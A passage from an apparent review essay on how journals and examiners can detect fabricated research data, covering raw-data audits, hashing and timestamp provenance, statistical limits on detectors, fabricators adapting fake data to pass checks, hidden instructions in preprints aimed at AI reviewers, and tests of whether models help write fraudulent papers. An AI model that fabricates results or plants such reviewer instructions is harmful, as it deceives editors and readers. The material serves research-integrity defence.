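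The researchers also have to measure the checker's sensitivity for each new model. Otherwise, a falling rate of detected fabrications could mean either that agents fabricate less or that their fabrications have become harder to spot. To measure sensitivity, the researchers could plant known fabrications in some papers and have people examine a random sample of the claims that the checker verified.

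To be reasonably sure of detecting a fall in the share of papers with invented results from 50% to 25%, researchers would need about 60 papers from each model. To detect a fall from 10% to 5%, they would need about 435 from each, which would cost nearly $490,000 per model at FARS's price.

Fixed tasks get easier as models improve, but users tend to give better agents harder work. The test therefore also needs a set of tasks that is renewed each year and chosen so that the best agents fail about half of them. If fabrication became less common on the fixed tasks but not on the renewed ones, it would mostly depend on how far a task exceeds the agent's ability, and better models alone would not end it. If it became less common on both, agents would be getting better at admitting that they could not finish the work.

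## Whether raw data can prove that a study took place

The software that runs an AI research agent usually logs what the agent does, but in a hospital or laboratory, the researchers choose which records to keep and which to show an editor. Some journals have asked researchers for their raw data anyway, and those journals' experience is the best available test of requiring authors to prove they did the work.

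### What editors found when they asked

By 2017 John Carlisle, who devised the check on baseline tables, was so worried about false data that he began examining every randomised trial submitted to *Anaesthesia*, where he is an editor. *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (2020) reports the results. At first he requested individual participant data only when something looked suspicious, such as an improbable baseline table or an author with a record of false data. In early 2019 the journal began requesting the data routinely for trials from the seven countries that submitted the most manuscripts (Egypt, mainland China, India, Iran, Japan, South Korea and Turkey).

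Carlisle searched the spreadsheets for repeated sequences, impossible values and wrong calculations. He found false data in 67 of the 153 trials with spreadsheets (44%), but in only 6 of the 373 trials without them (2%). He judged 40 of the 153 (26%) to be so flawed that a journal would have had to retract them, and called these "zombie" trials. Mo and colleagues describe the 26% as fabricated, but Carlisle's category also includes trials he thought were ruined by incompetence.

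The trials with spreadsheets were not a random sample, so some of the gap between 44% and 2% comes from whom Carlisle asked for data. Comparing the two periods helps with this problem because it counts every trial he assessed.

| Period | Trials | With patient records | False data found | Judged fatally flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2017 to March 2019 | 314 | 16 (5%) | 12 (4%) | 8 (3%) |
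| March 2019 to March 2020 | 212 | 137 (65%) | 61 (29%) | 35 (17%) |

If 29% of the earlier trials also contained false data, Carlisle should have found about 90 cases in the first period, but he found 12. He may have become better at spotting problems, and the mix of trials may have changed, but most likely, most false data can't be detected from manuscripts alone. His baseline test would not have helped much. The *New England Journal of Medicine* used a p-value below .01 as its threshold for investigating a trial, and only 12 of the 73 trials with false data had p-values that low.

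The 44% figure depends on Carlisle's judgement alone. In *Hundreds of thousands of zombie randomised trials circulate among us*, an editorial published with the audit, Ioannidis (2020) points out that nobody measured how often a second assessor would have agreed. He also thinks that Carlisle caught mostly careless people, who had pasted large blocks of data across a spreadsheet, and that more skilful fabricators would have escaped detection.

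Carlisle admits that he missed things. He noticed repeated sequences in one spreadsheet only at the paper's fourth revision, and the authors then explained that an uncredited medical student had made up the data. In another case, the journal obtained the spreadsheet in the month it published the trial. Carlisle found the copied segments after sorting the patients by age, height and weight, and he spent more than 24 hours on that file.

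*No raw data, no science* (Miyakawa, 2020) describes 180 manuscripts that Tsuyoshi Miyakawa handled as editor-in-chief of *Molecular Brain* between 2017 and 2019. He requested raw data for 41 of them, usually because the results looked "too beautiful to be true". Authors withdrew 21 of these without sending any data. He rejected another 19 because the data sent were inadequate, and accepted one. In seven cases the raw data did not match the results in the paper.

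Miyakawa cannot show that most of the 41 studies never happened. Some authors may have found it easier to submit to a journal that asked for less. He had also told them to report exact p-values and correct for multiple tests, which some may have wanted to avoid. And he asked only about manuscripts he already distrusted. His suggestion that more than a quarter of all submissions might involve fabrication comes from informal Twitter polls.

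Other journals later published 14 of the 40 manuscripts that Miyakawa had rejected or that authors had withdrawn. Twelve of the 14 appeared in journals whose policies required or recommended sharing raw data with readers on request, so he asked the authors for their data. Ten did not reply, one refused, and one sent data for a single sample per condition when there should have been six.

*Anaesthesia* has since tried requesting patient data for every trial it sends for peer review. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (2025), by Paul Bramley, an editor at the journal, reports on 68 trials sent for review in 2023 and 2024. Researchers supplied patient data for 59 (87%), and one group withdrew its paper. Researchers on six trials (9%) found mistakes in their own manuscripts after receiving the request, so the requests were useful even if none of the trials was fraudulent.

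Bramley did not check whether the 59 files were genuine. A refusal to share data might make an editor more suspicious, but a spreadsheet should not reassure the editor until somebody has examined it, because the 67 trials that Carlisle identified as false also came with spreadsheets.

### Does it help to ask for everything?

Frolov and Kravchenko want to see the whole record of a study rather than a single spreadsheet, because the record's thousands of files, including the traces of every change of plan, all have to agree.

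Simple arithmetic shows the appeal of this argument. Suppose each invented file has a probability *e* of containing a contradiction that an examiner would notice, independently of the others. The chance that the examiner notices a contradiction in at least one of *n* files is then 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is one in 1,000, that chance is about 1% for ten files and 95% for 3,000.

The word "independently" suits a tool that loses track of its own changes, as Frolov and Kravchenko's did, but not an agent that writes code, which doesn't have to keep track of the data. A program can produce any number of files from the same settings, and they will agree because they have a common source. Any mistake in the program will appear in all of them, so 3,000 files are not much better evidence than ten.

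It is unclear how well current agents could fabricate convincing raw data. The best agent in *PaperBenchX* fully reproduced only 13 of 93 studies, which suggests that simulating a real experiment is still difficult. But those agents had to match a known result, while a fabricator only needs a believable one.

In the earlier worked example, 90% of honest authors but only 20% of fabricators could produce convincing files, so requests for raw data left 49 honest papers and 128 fakes under suspicion. If agents raised the 20% to 80%, the same 49 honest papers would stay under suspicion, but only 32 fakes would. Convincing files would then multiply the odds that a paper was honest by about 1.1 (90% divided by 80%) instead of 4.5 (90% divided by 20%), so they would hardly be worth requesting.

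A large volume of raw data still helps if the files contain things that a fabricator wouldn't think to simulate, such as the pattern of peaks peculiar to one device. Records kept by other people are a more lasting obstacle to fabrication. A hospital has its own admissions list, and a shared microscope may have a booking log. A fabricator can write a program to make a thousand invented files agree with each other, but needs an accomplice or access to somebody else's computer to make them agree with the records there.

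### What each kind of provenance proves

Different forms of provenance, the record of where data came from and what was done to them, protect against different kinds of fabrication.

Under ICMJE's *Clinical Trials*, researchers must register a trial publicly no later than the day the first patient consents. Registration proves that they announced a plan by a certain date, but not that they enrolled anyone. When Bramley and colleagues followed up 209 of the trials submitted to *Anaesthesia*, they found that 33 of the 35 "problematic" ones (94%) were registered, as were 93% of the rest. Registration therefore did not help the editors identify which trials to distrust, although it remains useful against researchers who change their planned outcomes afterwards.

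A hash function turns data into a short code, called a hash, that changes completely if even one value changes. *Data-NoMAD* (Gordon, Samii and Su, 2025) describes a tool that calculates a hash for every column of a survey dataset when the researcher downloads it from the survey platform. Anyone can later compare the published file with the stored hashes and see which columns were altered, added or deleted.

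Gordon and colleagues show how little data a fraud may need to alter. In their invented survey of 100 people, 67% of the control group and 77% of the treatment group intend to vote, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = .26). Changing four answers in the control group lowers its share to 58% and the p-value to .047. Readers could not detect the change from a printed table, but the hash of the altered column would no longer match the original.

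The tool, which was still in development in January 2025, cannot protect data before they are downloaded. Some platforms let researchers edit or delete responses before then, and an accomplice or a bot can fill in the survey many times. Checking the hash would then show that the file is unaltered, even though it contains false answers.

A researcher can get a trusted timestamp for a file by sending its hash to an outside service, which returns a signed statement of when it received the hash. Dasgupta and Nuyujukian (2025), in *An open framework for archival, reproducible, and transparent science*, recommend doing this throughout data collection and after every saved change to the analysis code, and point to free tools for both. The timestamp proves that the file existed by that time, so someone who fabricates data after receiving a request for it can't pass it off as old.

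Someone who planned the fraud from the start could still have created fake files while the study was supposedly running, so that their timestamps fit. That takes longer and needs more foresight, so timestamps should deter improvised fraud more than planned fraud. Many fabricators may care about speed. In Bramley's follow-up, the problematic trials reached the journal a median of 149 days after recruitment ended, compared with 309 days for the others. But those dates came from the authors and were often missing, and a few honest teams may just work fast.

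An instrument could hold a secret key and sign each file it records. The signature would show that the file came from that instrument and had not been changed since, but not what was in the sample holder, if anything. *Spectrum of Liability* (2026), a study of radio recordings as evidence after accidents at sea, describes the same limit. Someone who controls the recording computer could feed it an artificial signal, and the system would still seal the result. The study recommends signed instrument software, tamper-resistant hardware and independent receivers, but says a gap remains between what is "recorded" and what is "physically observed".

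A reading from a second sensor can help confirm that a logged step in an experiment took place. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) gives the example of a laboratory robot whose log contains a command to dispense 100 microlitres of liquid. The log proves only that the robot received the command, so a reading from a balance or a flow sensor is better evidence that the liquid moved.

Computing has gone furthest in this direction. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026) describes a system for testing computer hardware in which a second physical device repeats a calculation and also signs the result. For one class of results, a mathematical check rejects a false number with probability 1 − 2⁻ᵏ, where *k* sets how thorough the check is. At *k* = 20, a false number has less than one chance in a million of passing. Repeating the calculation works as a check because two devices that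 run it correctly produce identical digits. Two groups of patients never produce identical data, so a clinical trial cannot be verified this way.

**Proprietary formats.** Frolov and Kravchenko suggest that a manufacturer's closed file format might help, since current AI tools are unlikely to produce files that pass the manufacturer's own validation. Reeves-McLaren makes a similar point about laboratory X-ray instruments, which automatically record details such as tube voltage, detector type and the time of each scan. A valid file suggests that the instrument, or its software, produced it. However, this protection depends on secrecy and would disappear once somebody worked out the format. Honest readers may also be unable to open the file without the manufacturer's program.

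Site visitors can compare rows of a spreadsheet with medical records that other hospital staff wrote for other purposes. Of all these methods, this comes closest to proving that a trial took place, although it does not settle whether someone measured and recorded the outcomes truthfully. For trials with several sites, software can do some of the checking by comparing data between sites, and the US Food and Drug Administration signed a three-year agreement with one supplier, CluePoints, in 2024. But Mo and colleagues note that this comparison fails when a trial has only one site. All 35 problematic trials in Bramley's follow-up had one site, as did most of the other trials.

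Journals also have no power to inspect a hospital. *Anaesthesia* had great difficulty getting universities and other employers to investigate suspicious trials, and Carlisle mentions one institution that had not finished its investigation after more than a year.

Frolov and Kravchenko rightly call replication the strongest proof of a discovery, but it tests whether a claim is true, not whether the authors did the study. Other laboratories may confirm a result that someone invented to match theory, and may fail to confirm an honest result from a small sample. Replication is also rare. Reeves-McLaren cites a finding that nobody had independently remade 89% of one family of porous materials within 5 to 11 years of publication. *Organic Syntheses*, one of the few journals that require replication before publication, rejected 7.5% of submissions between 2010 and 2016 because the procedure didn't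 work.

### What mandates have achieved

Most journals still require much less than this. The ICMJE requires clinical trial authors to state whether they will share patient data, but lets them answer no. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guideline for reporting randomised trials, reports that most such trials do not share their data.

*The BMJ* used to accept a promise to share data on reasonable request, but found that some authors broke it. *Mandatory data and code sharing for research published by The BMJ* (Loder, Macdonald and colleagues, 2024) announced that from May 2024 researchers would have to put trial data in a public repository before publication. It also required analysis code for all research. *Availability of individual patient data* (2026) compared trials from before and after the change. The number with openly available patient data rose from none of 32 in 2023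 to 19 of 33 (58%) in 2025. Another seven papers linked to a repository that yielded no data. In five other medical journals, the share with open data was between 0% and 5.6%.

So a mandate works far better than encouragement, but someone has to open the links. The *Journal of Clinical Investigation* requires every individual value behind a graph when authors first submit a paper, according to *Publishing gold standard science* (2025). Reviewers can then examine these values, but a list of values is about the easiest kind of raw data to invent.

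*Anaesthesia* privately requests the patient data for every trial it is about to accept, and an editor reruns the analysis and looks for signs of false data. In *Requiring clinical trial patient level data when a manuscript is accepted* (2025), Bramley reports that more than 87% of authors comply. He suggests that the timing helps, because authors still want the journal to publish their paper. Depositing the data publicly lets outsiders examine it too. A journal could reasonably do both, using the private request to catch fabrication before publication.

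### Privacy, cost and unequal burden

Sharing raw data from a trial can compromise patients' privacy. The risk of identifying them is greatest in rare diseases, as *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guideline for trial protocols, acknowledges. It recommends seeking consent for sharing when patients enrol and storing anonymised data in an archive. Sending data confidentially to a journal exposes patients less than publishing it openly. Of the 68 groups that Bramley asked for data, only one refused on ethical grounds. If each column is hashed separately, researchers can also remove names and addresses without invalidating the hashes of the other columns.

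These measures only partly resolve the conflict. Anonymised files lack the birth dates and visit dates that exposed some of the first AI-made trials, and even an honest author can't share data if their hospital forbids it. In such cases, sending an inspector to check the records at the hospital seems better than granting an exemption.

Storing a spreadsheet costs little, but storing the data from some laboratory work costs a lot. Frolov and Kravchenko estimate that a single study's files take up from hundreds of megabytes to terabytes. According to Dasgupta and Nuyujukian, the free archive Zenodo accepts 50 gigabytes per deposit, or 200 on request. Miyakawa's public database of mouse behaviour holds only numbers, because he lacked the money to store the video. A laboratory could spend less by timestamping the hashes of all its files and uploading only the few that an editor picks at random.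 If it later altered any of the other files, they would no longer match their hashes.

Reading the files is the larger task. Carlisle told Ioannidis that he spent about three hours on each trial that had a spreadsheet. For the 137 trials in the second period, that is roughly one working day a week. He thinks that most journals could employ a part-time analyst, while Bramley warns that many lack the money and expertise. Checking all 650 flagged papers in the worked example would take about 1,950 hours, a little more than a year of full-time work, if they were all as simple to check as a trial spreadsheet.

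Requests for raw data can also be unfair. *Anaesthesia* at first made them routine for only seven countries, which is one reason it found so many false trials there. Carlisle wonders whether his expectations made him more likely to see problems in submissions from China and Egypt. Ioannidis used the rates of false trials to estimate that those seven countries might have produced 200,000 to 300,000 of them, but the Egyptian rate of 100% came from seven spreadsheets. *Anaesthesia* now asks every author for data, which removes the worst of this unfairness. Poorly funded hospitals will still find the request harder to meet, so Mo and colleagues argue that screening tools and expertise should be shared infrastructure.

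### A trial of proof itself

Nobody knows how many invented studies come with records good enough to pass inspection. To find out, organisers could recruit 40 real studies and have observers confirm the work as it happened. Other teams would use the strongest current AI agents, with a fixed budget, to prepare records for 40 similar studies that never took place. Examiners who did not know how many of the studies were real would see each paper first, then the data behind its figures, then the complete files, and finally outside evidence such as timestamps, hospital admissions and one repeat measurement on a stored sample. At each stage they would decide which studies they believed were real.

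Forty fakes would probably be enough to distinguish a stage that catches half of them from one that catches 80%. If the complete files exposed many more fakes than the figure data did, Frolov and Kravchenko's argument would have passed its hardest test. If detection improved only when the outside evidence was added, journals would be wasting their authors' time by demanding thousands of files. The 40 real studies matter just as much, because they would show how often honest researchers fail each stage. Their records might be tidier than usual, since the researchers would know they were being watched.

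A journal with a routine like *Anaesthesia*'s could run a second test on real submissions. It would choose 60 trials at random from those whose spreadsheets had passed and send someone to the hospitals to look for the patients. Authors would agree to a possible visit when they submit. If all 60 checked out, invented trials would probably make up less than 5% of those that pass the spreadsheet check. Even two or three trials without patients would mean that a skilled fabricator can already satisfy an editor who asks for raw data.

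## What happens if models learn to make plausible numbers

Most checks for fabricated results work by detecting mistakes in them. A language model that invents patient records may get the correlations wrong, and one that invents a results table may repeat values too often. These mistakes should shrink as models improve. According to statistical theory, the smallest mistake any test can find depends mostly on how much data the examiner has.

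### The limit on every detector

Choose any property that a program could look for in a paper, such as a 5 as the last digit of the first mean. Some share of honest papers will have it, and so will some share of fabricated ones. The total variation distance, or TV, is the largest gap between those two shares that any property can produce, however complicated the property. In symbols,

TV = max |P_honest(*E*) − P_fake(*E*)|,

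where *E* is a property, P is the share of papers that have it, and the maximum is over all possible properties.

Being flagged by a check is also a property, so a check's sensitivity can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this into a limit on AUROC. If the false positive rate is *f*, the sensitivity can be at most *f* + TV, and never more than 1. The area under that ceiling, as *f* goes from 0 to 1, gives

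AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

The limit on a detector's AUROC was derived for AI-written text, but it holds for any two distributions, and *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) applies it to AI-made images. If the total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.1, even the best possible detector has an AUROC of at most 0.595. If the distance is 0.5, the limit is 0.875.

Editors need a larger TV than those figures suggest, because fakes are rare. If 2% of submissions are fabricated, a check that catches 80% of them can flag at most 1.6% of honest papers if half of the papers it flags are to be fabricated. That requires a TV of at least 0.78, so the distributions of honest and fabricated papers must overlap very little.

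At the other extreme, a program could draw its records from exactly the distribution that real patients follow. The TV would be zero, because a real study would be just as likely as the program to produce any given dataset. No statistical test of the data could distinguish fake from real, so an examiner would need outside evidence, such as a hospital's admissions list.

The formula does not show whether TV falls as models improve. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that better models imitate more closely, and they found that the estimated TV between human text and the output of GPT-2, a 2019 model, fell as the model got larger. They concede that TV is very hard to estimate from a limited sample of real text.

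A detector's results give a lower bound on TV. TAB-AUDIT did worse on GPT-5.2's papers than on GPT-4o's, but its AUROC of 0.883 on the newer papers still implies a TV of at least about 0.52. Those fakes were far from perfect imitations, although some of the difference probably came from their layout rather than their numbers.

### Why more data expose smaller mistakes

Suppose blood pressure among real patients follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points. A model invents values whose distribution has the right shape and spread, but a mean that is 1.5 points (0.1 standard deviations) too high. An examiner who knows both curves but sees only one value can do little better than guess, with an AUROC of 0.53.

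An examiner with 400 independent records can average them. The standard error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of records, so for 400 it is only 0.75. The model's mistake is now twice the standard error, and the best test has an AUROC of 0.92. For a mistake of *d* standard deviations and *n* records, the best AUROC is Φ(*d*√*n*/√2), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*.

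| Independent records | Best possible AUROC | Fakes caught at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 6% |
| 25 | 0.64 | 13% |
| 100 | 0.76 | 26% |
| 400 | 0.92 | 64% |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 94% |

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied to Sadasivan and colleagues in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, arguing that a limit such as 0.595 applies to one sample. As an examiner collects more independent samples, the TV between the two collections approaches 1, unless the distributions are identical. The number of samples needed grows with 1/TV², where TV is the value for a single sample, so a mistake half as large takes four times as many records to expose. In their example, someone trying to tell whether a bot runs a social media account can read hundreds of its posts.

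*Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey of the debate, likewise calls the impossibility argument pessimistic because it ignores how much text an examiner may have. Both sides are right, because a perfect imitation can't be detected from the data alone, but an imperfect one can be detected with enough data.

This gives journals a reason to ask for raw data even if the files are easy to invent. A results table may contain 30 numbers, while the file behind it contains thousands. It also shows that data forensics will fail first on small trials. The models that imitated Japanese hip-fracture patients got correlations wrong by about 0.1 on average, which is enough to detect in 1,000 records. In a trial of 50 patients, chance alone typically moves a weak correlation by 0.14, which would hide the same error.

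An investigator can partly compensate for small studies by combining all of an author's papers, as Carlisle did with baseline tables. Ten trials of 40 patients contain as many records as one trial of 400. But this works only if the author's fabricated data repeat the same kind of mistake across papers.

### Where the calculation breaks down

The AUROC of 0.92 applies to an examiner who knows exactly what real patients look like, but hospitals differ. Suppose a hospital's true average typically lies 0.1 standard deviations from the national one, and the fakes vary just as much. The best AUROC on 400 records then falls to 0.74, and it can't exceed 0.76 even with unlimited records. This is because patients from one hospital resemble each other. *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) gives the general rule that *n* records with a shared correlation *ρ* carry only as much information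 as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. Here *ρ* is 0.01, so the 400 records count as about 80.

Carlisle's baseline check mostly avoids this problem because it compares a trial's randomised groups with each other and needs no reference data from similar hospitals. Few other checks have as firm a basis for comparison.

The calculation also assumes that the examiner knows which mistake to look for. If the examiner instead tests 25 features, with a stricter threshold for each to keep the overall false positive rate near 5%, the chance of catching the fake with 400 records drops from 64% to 19%. With 1,000 records it rises to 61%, so more data can compensate for not knowing the mistake in advance.

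More data do not help against someone who alters a few genuine records. In the invented survey by Gordon and colleagues, changing four of 100 answers made the result significant, and an honest survey could easily have produced the altered file. In a survey of 10,000 people with the same starting p-value, about 40 changes, or 0.4% of the answers, would have the same effect. Small faults are easier to see in a larger dataset, but a fabricator can also get a significant result by changing a smaller share of it.

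The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because examiners sometimes find impossible records, such as a patient who received more rehabilitation than could fit into the hospital stay. A few of these can be stronger evidence of fabrication than a slightly wrong average over hundreds of patients, if typing errors can't explain them.

### When a check becomes a target

If fabricators know what a check measures, they can revise fake data until they pass, much as Taloni's team used the faults in its first eye-surgery datasets to improve the second batch. Passing the check then gives an editor weaker evidence that the data are real.

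Kamitani and Shirakawa compare this with a generative adversarial network, in which one program makes fake items and another learns to recognise them, each training against the other. If the first program learns to match the real distribution exactly, the second can do no better than chance at telling real items from fake ones. They therefore recommend keeping any learned check that sees only the finished product out of the process that trains or revises the generator.

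AI reviewers provide the clearest experimental evidence of this. Wang and colleagues describe a study in which researchers repeatedly rewrote papers in response to an AI reviewer's comments without changing the methods, data or results. Across three reviewer models, scores rose by an average of 1.21 points on a ten-point scale. The reviewers sometimes softened or dropped criticism of weaknesses that were still in the papers.

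How much a check weakens once it is public depends on what someone has to do to pass it. GRIM weakens little, because averages calculated from an invented dataset pass it anyway. A trained detector can weaken a lot, since small changes in presentation may be enough to get past it. A comparison with a hospital's own records should weaken least, because knowing about the check doesn't add invented patients to those records. Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend designing checks so that the easiest way to pass is to do the research.

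### Secret tools and open ones

Scancar's team keeps its cancer screen secret so that paper mills can't test manuscripts against it. Secrecy probably delays them, but by less than it seems to. Wang and colleagues note that what influences one AI reviewer often influences another, so an author can test a manuscript on a substitute. A mill that submits hundreds of papers to a journal can also learn something about the screen by comparing the accepted papers with the rejected ones.

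Open tools help authors, who can run statcheck on their own manuscripts and fix honest mistakes before submission. Openness also lets outsiders measure false positive rates. Critics of GRIM could not have shown how people misuse it if its rules had been secret.

One compromise is to publish the method but keep one detail secret. The organisers of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, did this to catch reviewers who used language models after agreeing not to. They hid a different marker in each manuscript, so that a model asked to write the review would include an unusual phrase. In earlier tests of this approach, markers that prompted a random citation showed up in 98.6% of AI-written reviews on average. The organisers could describe the method openly because doing so did not reveal any particular marker.

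Guessing from style whether AI wrote a paper is much less reliable. When NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, ran a commercial-style detector on 969 position papers, the detector gave 28.2% of them its maximum AI score. When the detector analysed the same papers in 100-word windows, the high-confidence share was 12.7%.

A journal could adapt the compromise to numbers by publishing a long list of checks and choosing at random which to run on each paper. This would help only if it were hard to simulate data that pass every check on the list. Journals can also save files and test them again years later, so a fabricator would have to anticipate checks that nobody has invented yet.

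### How false findings pile up

Kamitani and Shirakawa, who published *Phantom Evidence* in July 2026, are less concerned with individual fakes than with what happens to science when convincing results become cheap. They measure the value of a convincing result by a likelihood ratio:

Λ = P(convincing | true) / P(convincing | not true).

Their main example comes from their own field, which uses recordings of brain activity to reconstruct images that people have seen. AI image generators make nearly every reconstruction look realistic. If 95% of genuine reconstructions and 90% of spurious ones look real, Λ is 1.06, and a realistic picture is almost no evidence that the method works. If the test is instead to pick the original out of 100 candidates, a genuine method might succeed 90% of the time and a spurious one 1%, which makes Λ 90. When Λ is close to 1, a convincing finding is hardly more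 likely to be true than any other tested idea.

They then compare how fast researchers produce results with how fast other people verify them. If a useless analysis gives a convincing result once in 50 attempts, a researcher who tries ten a day has an even chance of a false success within three and a half days. They assume that the illusion fades with a time constant of ten years, so half of it remains after about seven years. AI speeds up the analyses much more than it speeds up new data collection by independent teams.

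The amount of false evidence in a field is roughly the number of misleading papers published each year, times how misleading each one is, times how many years each stays in circulation. If 100 equally misleading papers appear each year and stay in circulation for ten years, about 1,000 are circulating at once. If AI doubles the number published each year, the total rises to 2,000. If investigators are also overloaded and papers stay in circulation for 15 years instead of ten, it rises to 3,000.

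Judging checks only by the share of fakes they catch can hide a rise in the number that get through. A publisher that catches 80% of 200 fakes lets 40 through. If the number of fakes doubles and the publisher still catches 80%, its checks have kept pace by that measure, but 80 fakes now reach readers. It would have to catch 90% to keep the number at 40.

The model is a sketch, and the ten years and the exponential fading are assumptions. It also covers more than fabrication, since an honest researcher who tries many analyses and reports the best one adds to the stock too. Multiplying the three quantities works only if every false paper is eventually corrected. Kamitani and Shirakawa themselves expect that some never will be, in which case the stock keeps growing instead of levelling off.

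Their assumption that verification stays slow is most convincing for work with patients, animals and materials, and less so for computational research, where coding agents can already rerun an experiment and compare the output with the paper. Fields where computers can do the checking may therefore limit their false findings while clinical medicine accumulates more.

### Will models refuse?

AI companies could reduce the supply of fakes by training models to refuse requests for them. Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* reported in March 2026 that Alexander Alemi, an Anthropic researcher acting in a personal capacity, and Paul Ginsparg, the physicist who founded the preprint server arXiv, had tested 13 models. Their simulated users ranged from curious amateurs with a theory about gravity to people planning deliberate fraud. When each request was made only once,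 GPT-5 refused or redirected all of them. When the simulated users sent simple follow-ups, every model eventually helped with at least some requests.

The experiment counted useful information as help, not only finished papers, and some requests came from amateurs with no intention to deceive, so the results don't show that all 13 models would invent a dataset. Claude models were the most resistant, while Grok models and early GPT versions did worst. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did most of the design and execution, so an outside replication would make the ranking more convincing.

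Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's safety tests, used a stricter measure by counting how often a model began writing content that could be used for fraud. Opus 4.6 did so for one of 90 prompts, or about 1%, compared with more than 30% for Grok-3. With only 90 prompts, the true rate for Opus 4.6 could be as high as 6%. Another Claude model judged the answers, and Grok-3 was not xAI's newest model at the time.

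Whether models refuse dishonest requests depends heavily on wording. In *SciIntBench*, Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna (2026) tested 16 models from six companies on 1,350 prompts, a fifth of them legitimate. The models refused 79.4% of the most openly dishonest requests but only 28.3% of the most disguised ones. Newer models refused more often, but the gap remained, and fabrication was among the categories that models handled worst. Models also refused openly dishonest requests less often when the user presented the dishonesty as a shortcut under pressure (71.6%) than when the user seemed naive (90.5%).

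Some disguised requests are hard to refuse because honest people make similar ones. Barr and colleagues wanted artificial patient records for teaching, and programmers need invented data to test software. A model can't determine whether the user will later present the data as results from a real trial. A user refused by one model can also try another, so how much refusals achieve depends largely on the most permissive of the capable models.

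Reducing accidental fabrication may not reduce deliberate fraud. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, describes the model as less likely than previous models to invent inputs or falsely claim to have finished a task, but it cooperates with human misuse somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5. The card has no section on junk science like the one for Opus 4.6, so it does not show whether the 1% figure still holds.

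### Why watermarks do little for numbers

A company can also make its models' output easier to recognise. In one common text watermarking scheme, a secret key sorts the possible next words into a "green" and a "red" list at each step, and the model favours the green ones. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the green words and find more than chance would produce. In the earlier formula, this increases the TV between the model's text and human text, so the AUROC limit can come close to 1 however well the model writes.

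Watermarking works poorly for fabricated data. An agent that invents a dataset usually writes a program, and the values come from the program's random-number generator, not from the model's choice of words. The watermark would be in the code, which the journal may never see. Rewording weakens a watermark in the article, and Frolov and Kravchenko's objection still applies, since a fabricator can use a model from a company that doesn't add watermarks.

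Like a detector of AI prose, a watermark can show that AI produced the content but not that the results are fabricated. Watermarks could be more useful for images, because a photograph presented as a real blot should not have come from an image generator.

### Little evidence of a real arms race

Wang and colleagues define an arms race strictly. Somebody must change a signal that others rely on, the others must respond, and the response must change incentives enough to prompt another move. They found plenty of evidence for the first steps. For example, an audit in July 2025 found 18 preprints with hidden instructions asking AI reviewers for favourable assessments, and conferences have since introduced rules against such instructions. But studies rarely follow the same people through a whole sequence, so they found little direct evidence of authors adapting after a rule was introduced.

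Paper mills come closer to meeting the definition. The Russian mill's fake contracts and the Indian mill's disabled export function were responses to particular investigations, and they made the next ones harder. But these changes hid the trade in authorship and did not improve the numbers in the papers.

Nobody has yet documented fabricators improving their data in response to a published statistical check. Perhaps most of them don't bother, because journals so seldom look at the data. Successful adaptation would also go almost unnoticed, since the papers would pass the checks. The lack of documented cases is therefore only weak evidence that checks can keep pace, but it does suggest that laboratory demonstrations of what a determined fabricator could do are a poor guide to what most fabricators are doing.

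### Data that would show who is ahead

A yearly benchmark could measure whether the checks are keeping up technically. Organisers would make new fakes each year with the strongest current models, add genuine papers with verified data, and save a copy of every check as it stood. They would then run every check on every year's fakes, with all checks set to the same false positive rate. Running old checks on new fakes would show how quickly checks go out of date, and running new checks on old fakes would show how many fakes investigators could catch in hindsight. The checks would be keeping up if each year's version caught at least as large a share of that year's fakes as earlier versions caught in their own years.

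The benchmark can't show how real authors behave, so a publisher would have to run an experiment on submissions. It could announce one new check, such as a test of baseline tables, and secretly measure a second sign of fabrication without acting on it. Investigators would also request and examine raw data for a random sample of papers submitted before and after the announcement.

| Announced sign | Secret sign | Fabricated share in the random sample | Most likely explanation |
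|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | Falls | Fabricators stopped or went to other journals |
| Falls | No change | No change | Fabricators adapted to the announced check |
| Falls | Falls | No change | Fakes improved in general |
| No change | No change | No change | Fabricators did not respond |

If the announced sign appears in 2% of submissions, the publisher would need about 2,300 manuscripts from each period to be reasonably sure of detecting a fall to 1%. A large publisher receives that many in days. The raw-data sample would cost the most, but without it the publisher couldn't tell whether a fall in flags meant less fabrication or better evasion.

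Comparing journals that adopt the check with similar ones that don't would help rule out other causes, such as a new model released in the same month. The publisher should also trace its rejected manuscripts. Some that Miyakawa rejected later appeared in other journals, so an improvement at one journal may come from problem papers moving to others.

To measure the stock of false findings, someone would have to record when each unreliable paper was published, when it was first publicly questioned and when the journal acted. Retraction notices already provide the first and last dates, and PubPeer comments often provide the second. If the time between publication and the first public doubt shrank while random audits found no more fabricated papers than before, investigators would be catching up with fabricators, even if journals remained slow to retract.

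## What journals and preprint servers do, and what they could change

Catching a fabricated paper helps readers only if a journal then rejects, corrects or retracts it. Invented references are a useful test of whether journals do this, because they are the easiest fabrication to prove. An editor can search for the cited paper and find that it does not exist. An invented reference shows that the authors failed to check part of what they submitted, though it is not itself a fabricated result.

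### Invented references in published papers

In *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet*, Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026) audited nearly 2.5 million papers that appeared between January 2023 and mid-February 2026 in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. The papers contained 125.6 million references, and 97.1 million of these (77%) included the number that the PubMed database gives each article it lists. A program looked up each number and compared the listed article with the printed reference.

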